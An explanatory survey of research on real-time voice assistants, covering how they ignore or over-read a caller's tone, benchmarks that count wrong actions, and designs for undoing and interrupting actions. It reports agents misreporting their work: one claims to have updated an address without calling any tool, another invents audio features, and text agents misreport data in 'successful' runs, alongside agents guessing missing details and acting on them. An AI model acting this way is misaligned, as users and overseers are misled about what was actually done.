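In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on simulated phone calls. The words in each call seemed routine, but the synthetic voice speaking them suggested a problem. Each system took each call five times.

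| Call | What the systems did |
|---|---|
| A sarcastic caller agrees to volunteer at a food drive | Enrolled the caller in 20 of 20 runs |
| A frightened caller authorises a transfer of $8,400 | Approved it in 19 of 20 runs |
| A crying caller tells an emergency dispatcher that nothing is wrong | Ended the call routinely in 20 of 20 runs |

Three of the four systems could detect the speaker's tone but didn't use it when deciding what to do. When Bartelds and colleagues asked them directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these three answered yes far more often for the emotional or sarcastic recordings than for calm or sincere ones.

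Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, found a similar gap on a larger scale. His test, VoxParity, has 183 situations in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes the correct tool call. When the sound called for a protective action, the 28 systems he tested carried out the routine request in 41% of cases. They overreacted to 12% of calls where nothing was wrong. A cascade that worked only from a transcript did worse on both, at 58% and 15%.

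Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the average score of the four leading systems by only 0.04 out of 1, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28. When the systems had recognised panic, gasping or grief, they followed the words alone only 6% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time when they had recognised quieter states such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm. A reluctant or insincere "yes" is therefore the kind they are most likely to take literally even when they recognise the tone.

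On emotional calls, the leading systems clearly did better than a text-only pipeline when the instructions stated what to do, but showed no detectable advantage without such a rule. Many of these comparisons are exploratory because Mangla chose them after seeing the data. Most of the recordings were synthetic, and people had not checked the emotion in most of them.

### Reading too much into a voice

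An assistant can also hear emotion that isn't there. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, one of the systems Bartelds and colleagues tested, called a calm speaker frightened in 20 of 20 runs and a sincere speaker sarcastic in 20 of 20. People make this mistake too. Five listeners identified the emotion in every emotional clip, but also reported it in 4 of 15 judgements of neutral clips.

A model's explanation of what it heard is unreliable evidence. When an Australian voice read a passage about Italy, GPT Realtime 2 reported an Italian accent and described features of the sound that were not in the recording. A system that wrongly suspected a speaker was afraid could explain its suspicion just as fluently.

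Telling a system to pay attention to tone can make it escalate more requests without making it more accurate. With that instruction, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five transfers requested in a frightened voice to other staff, but also three of five requested in a calm one. A stronger instruction, which forbade the systems to act on the words alone when the voice suggested distress or coercion, worked better. With it, the four systems escalated 15 of 20 frightened requests and approved 16 of 20 calm ones. It made almost no difference to how they handled the crying caller.

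Even a low rate of overreaction matters when real danger is rare. If 10 of 1,000 callers who authorise a transfer were acting under pressure, then at the average rates in Mangla's test, the bank's assistant would carry out about four of the ten forced transfers and overreact to about 119 of the 990 ordinary ones. People whose voices shake because of age or illness might face such suspicion repeatedly. An assistant that hears better need not overreact more, since the systems tested overreacted about as often when they had only a transcript. Many of these errors therefore came from the words or the situation.

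The harm from overreacting to a caller's tone depends on what the assistant does. If it wrongly detects sarcasm and asks "Do you want me to sign you up?", the caller loses a few seconds. If it wrongly detects distress and freezes her account or sends the police, it does far more harm. Even when the assistant detects an emotion correctly, the caller may still mean the command. Someone who says sadly, "Fine, cancel the trip," still wants the trip cancelled.

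## Measuring and undoing wrong actions

Suppose an assistant orders a delivery to 50 Oak Street, the user objects, and the assistant cancels the order and places a new one for 15 Oak Street. The parcel arrives at the right address, but the first order was still a wrong action because the user did not want it.

A wrong action is different from a failed task. If the assistant says it can't place an order, the user has no delivery but nothing to undo. A failure can still do more harm than a wrong action. Missing a train because an alarm never rang is worse than losing a few seconds to the wrong song. Some wrong actions do no harm, such as searching for flights to Rome when the user wanted Milan. A useful test therefore records what each wrong action did as well as how many there were.

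### Scoring a delivery

In TRACE, a test method from Ivry and colleagues, a tester gives the same assistant two versions of a recording. In their delivery example, one version is the original request and the other replaces the word "fifteen" with silence. The goal is exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street. The assistant must not place a wrong order, even one it later cancels, and it must not order before the user has supplied the number. A conversation succeeds only if the assistant reaches the goal without breaking either rule.

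The table shows their hypothetical results for ten recordings, each tested in both versions. The last column applies the definition of a wrong action given above and is not part of TRACE.

| What the assistant does | Original | Number removed | Goal reached | Rule broken | Success | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders correctly at once | 9 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Orders to the wrong address, then cancels and reorders when the user objects | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
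| Asks for the number, then orders correctly | 0 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Asks for the number, but the user gives up | 0 | 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Guesses "fifteen" correctly and orders | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In this invented example, removing the number lowers the success rate from 90% to 60% and raises the share of conversations with a broken rule from 10% to 20%. Users also need an average of 0.8 extra turns instead of 0.1. A test that checked only for the right order at the end would give scores of 100% and 80%, and would miss both the reversed mistake and the two guesses.

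The assistant breaks more rules, but wrong actions fall from one to none because both guesses happened to be right. The user got what she wanted, but the assistant shouldn't get credit for lucky guesses, because a test is meant to predict how it will treat other users. If such guesses are right one time in ten, an assistant that makes them will send about nine parcels to the wrong address for every one it sends to the right address. A tester could drop the rule against guessing and run enough conversations for those mistakes to appear, but in a test with ten recordings, two lucky guesses can hide the problem.

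The objection is stronger if the assistant has some grounds for its guess. If a user has sent a parcel to 15 Oak Street every Friday for a year, a human assistant would probably fill in the number too. TRACE requires a question only if neither the remaining sound nor the context reveals the number, so the tester has to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough.

Ivry and colleagues have not yet tried TRACE on a range of real assistants. Their example also adds no noise to the user's answers, which makes recovery easier than it would be in a noisy room.

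### What current tests check

Few tests check what an assistant did. Negi and colleagues reviewed research published up to October 2, 2026, including 91 works that evaluate voice agents or similar systems. Only 13 of these inspected either a record of the actions executed or the state of an outside system, such as a database of orders. Of the 21 tests concerned with the results of actions, only five used real human speech. One of the five, Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, executes the assistant's tool calls on simulated services. Two others, WearVox and VGBench, only compare the calls a model proposes with the correct ones.

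The true numbers may be somewhat higher because the reviewers counted a check only if the paper described it. An AI assistant also proposed many of the works and drafted their classifications, which one author then approved.

A model can choose the right tool far more often than it gets the whole call right. Negi and colleagues cite a report on NemotronLabs VoiceChat, which scored 82.5% for choosing tools but got the tools and every argument right only 33.0% of the time. Even a correct call can fail if the service rejects it.

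*τ-Voice* simulates 278 customer-service calls to shops, airlines and phone companies, and checks each result by comparing the final database with the correct one. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions with noise, varied accents and interruptions. Most of the gap between text and voice was therefore already present with clean audio. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. The agent failed to act rather than taking a wrong action, but the user would have had no reason to try again.

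Voice agents have improved quickly since then. The *τ-Voice* team at Sierra reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on the English tasks, taken from Sierra's leaderboard in late October. That is about as high as GPT-5's original text score, although the conditions may have differed.

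### Why completion rates hide wrong actions

Completion rate does not distinguish between an assistant that fails to understand a request and one that carries it out wrongly. If two assistants each complete 70 of 100 deliveries, both have a completion rate of 70%, even if one tells the remaining 30 users that it could not understand the address and the other sends their parcels to strangers.

Checking the database at the end can also miss a mistake the assistant reversed. EVA-Bench, the test by Bogavelli and colleagues, calculates a short code from the final contents of the database and compares it with the code for the correct result. Any missing, wrong or extra change produces a different code. But if the assistant changes the wrong setting and then changes it back, the code is the same as if the mistake had never happened.

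EVA-Bench therefore also requires the agent to stay faithful to its instructions, the company's policies, the tool results and what the user said, and to speak details such as confirmation codes correctly. The table shows three of the twelve systems, each of which attempted every task five times.

| System | Tasks completed | Passed all three checks | Estimated chance of passing five times in a row |
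|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 74% | 47% | 28% |
| Cascade with Gemini-3-Flash | 74% | 49% | 27% |
| Cascade with GPT-5.4 | 61% | 50% | 22% |

The cascade with GPT-5.4 completed the fewest tasks of the three but passed all the checks about as often as the others. GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost most of its lead because of its low faithfulness scores, which averaged 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the GPT-5.4 cascade. Its users were more likely to get the right result, but also more likely to be told something false or have the agent skip a required confirmation.

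Tests of text agents show the same problem. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) evaluated three models on customer-service tasks and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking a policy or misreporting data.

A count of violations can mislead too, because many of them don't matter to the user. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by one model. But the most common violation across all of that model's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the test's rules but is much less serious than sending a parcel to the wrong house.

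OpenAI's evaluation guide for GPT-Live recommends following each request from the user's speech to the final state of the application. In its example, a caller asks for "a table for Maya on August 7—sorry, August 6". To pass, the assistant must create exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the booking tool succeeds. Other tests check that the assistant makes no booking when the caller only asks whether a table is free, and that an echo on the line does not lead to two bookings. Developers can use such tests to count wrong actions separately from tasks the assistant failed to finish.

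### Limiting the damage

An assistant can reduce the harm from a misunderstanding by saying what it is about to do. Saying "I'm sending the package to one-five Oak Street" lets the user object without making her answer a question. The assistant must then give her time to speak before it places the order. Some email services similarly delay each message for a few seconds so that the sender can withdraw it.

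The length of this cancellation window should depend on when the user is likely to notice the mistake. A few seconds may be enough if she is listening, but otherwise she may not notice until she reads a confirmation message an hour later. It is therefore better to keep the window open until the first step that is hard to reverse than to close it after a fixed number of seconds. If a courier collects parcels at five o'clock, for example, the assistant can let her change the address until then without delaying the delivery.

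For messages and payments, the assistant can prepare a draft and let the user send it. This works well when she can see a screen and the matter isn't urgent. But she may think she has already sent the message, so the draft prevents a wrong action but causes the task to fail.

The order of the steps also matters, as with the models that cancelled a flight before finding a new seat. If the assistant books the new flight first, the user can catch a misheard date while she still has the old booking.

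To reverse an action, the assistant also needs a record of what it did. "Undo that" is ambiguous if the assistant has just sent a message, changed an alarm and ordered a taxi. The record should show what the assistant heard, the exact tool call, and what the other software reported. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a system that tracks whether each task is waiting, running, completed, failed or cancelled. If the user adds something later, the system attaches it to the existing task instead of starting another. It also distinguishes between accepting a task and completing it, so the assistant can avoid saying "done" when a task is only queued.

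Xu and colleagues recommend checking the result of an action before telling the user that it succeeded. If the result is wrong, the assistant can try again, hand the problem to a person, or *compensate*, which means taking another action to offset the first. For example, it can ask a recipient to return money, but the recipient may refuse.

### Stopping the speech and stopping the action

If a user hears "Ordering for fifty Oak Street" and shouts "Stop!", the assistant stops speaking but does not necessarily stop the order, because one piece of software plays the speech and another places the order. The user assumes from the silence that the order has stopped too. To stop the order, which may already have reached the delivery company, the assistant has to send a separate cancellation, and the company may be unable to act on it in time.

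Cancelling the action whenever the user interrupts would cause different mistakes, because people also interrupt when they have heard enough or want to ask about something else. In the system *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* describes, an interruption stops only the current reply. Cancelling a task requires an explicit instruction, and the software doing the work must confirm the cancellation. If it isn't clear what "stop" refers to, a careful assistant would stop talking, hold any step it has not yet taken, and ask whether the user wants to cancel the order.

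The interruption may also be a correction. *IHBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who interrupts an explanation of an insurance claim to say, "Actually, it was my work address, not home." The assistant should change the address and continue the claim from the right step, rather than abandon the claim or carry on with the old address.

In *Joi-Bench-Task*, He and colleagues had a simulated user make five requests, then withdraw one while the assistant's tools were running. GPT-Live-1 handled the withdrawal correctly in 40% of 20 conversations, and the four other commercial systems did so in 85% to 95%. However, the test judged whether the assistant left the withdrawn result out of its spoken report, so an assistant could pass by not mentioning a task it had completed anyway. That is harmless for a weather forecast, but if the task were a bank transfer, the user would wrongly think she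 had stopped it.

Negi and colleagues examined reports on three voice systems in detail, and none of the reports measured the state of a task after an interruption. According to one report, users cannot interrupt NemotronLabs VoiceChat while a tool is running, which is when they may most need to.

### What nobody can undo

Some actions cannot be undone once another person notices them. After the Portland employee had listened to the recording, deleting it could not make the conversation private again.

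Physical actions can be just as final. Xu and colleagues point out that editing a record does not necessarily undo a physical change. An assistant can relock a door it unlocked by mistake, but somebody may already have walked in. Xu and colleagues describe a robot controller, MIRA, that reduces this problem by planning a long movement but committing to only a short part at a time. If the user says something while the robot is moving, the controller can still change the rest.

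Because a cancellation window doesn't help with actions like these, the assistant needs to be surer of what the user meant before it starts. The same is true of some actions that seem easy to reverse. If a user asks for an alarm at six and the assistant sets it for seven, she can quickly correct the time if she notices before going to bed, but if she doesn't notice until the alarm wakes her, she has already overslept.
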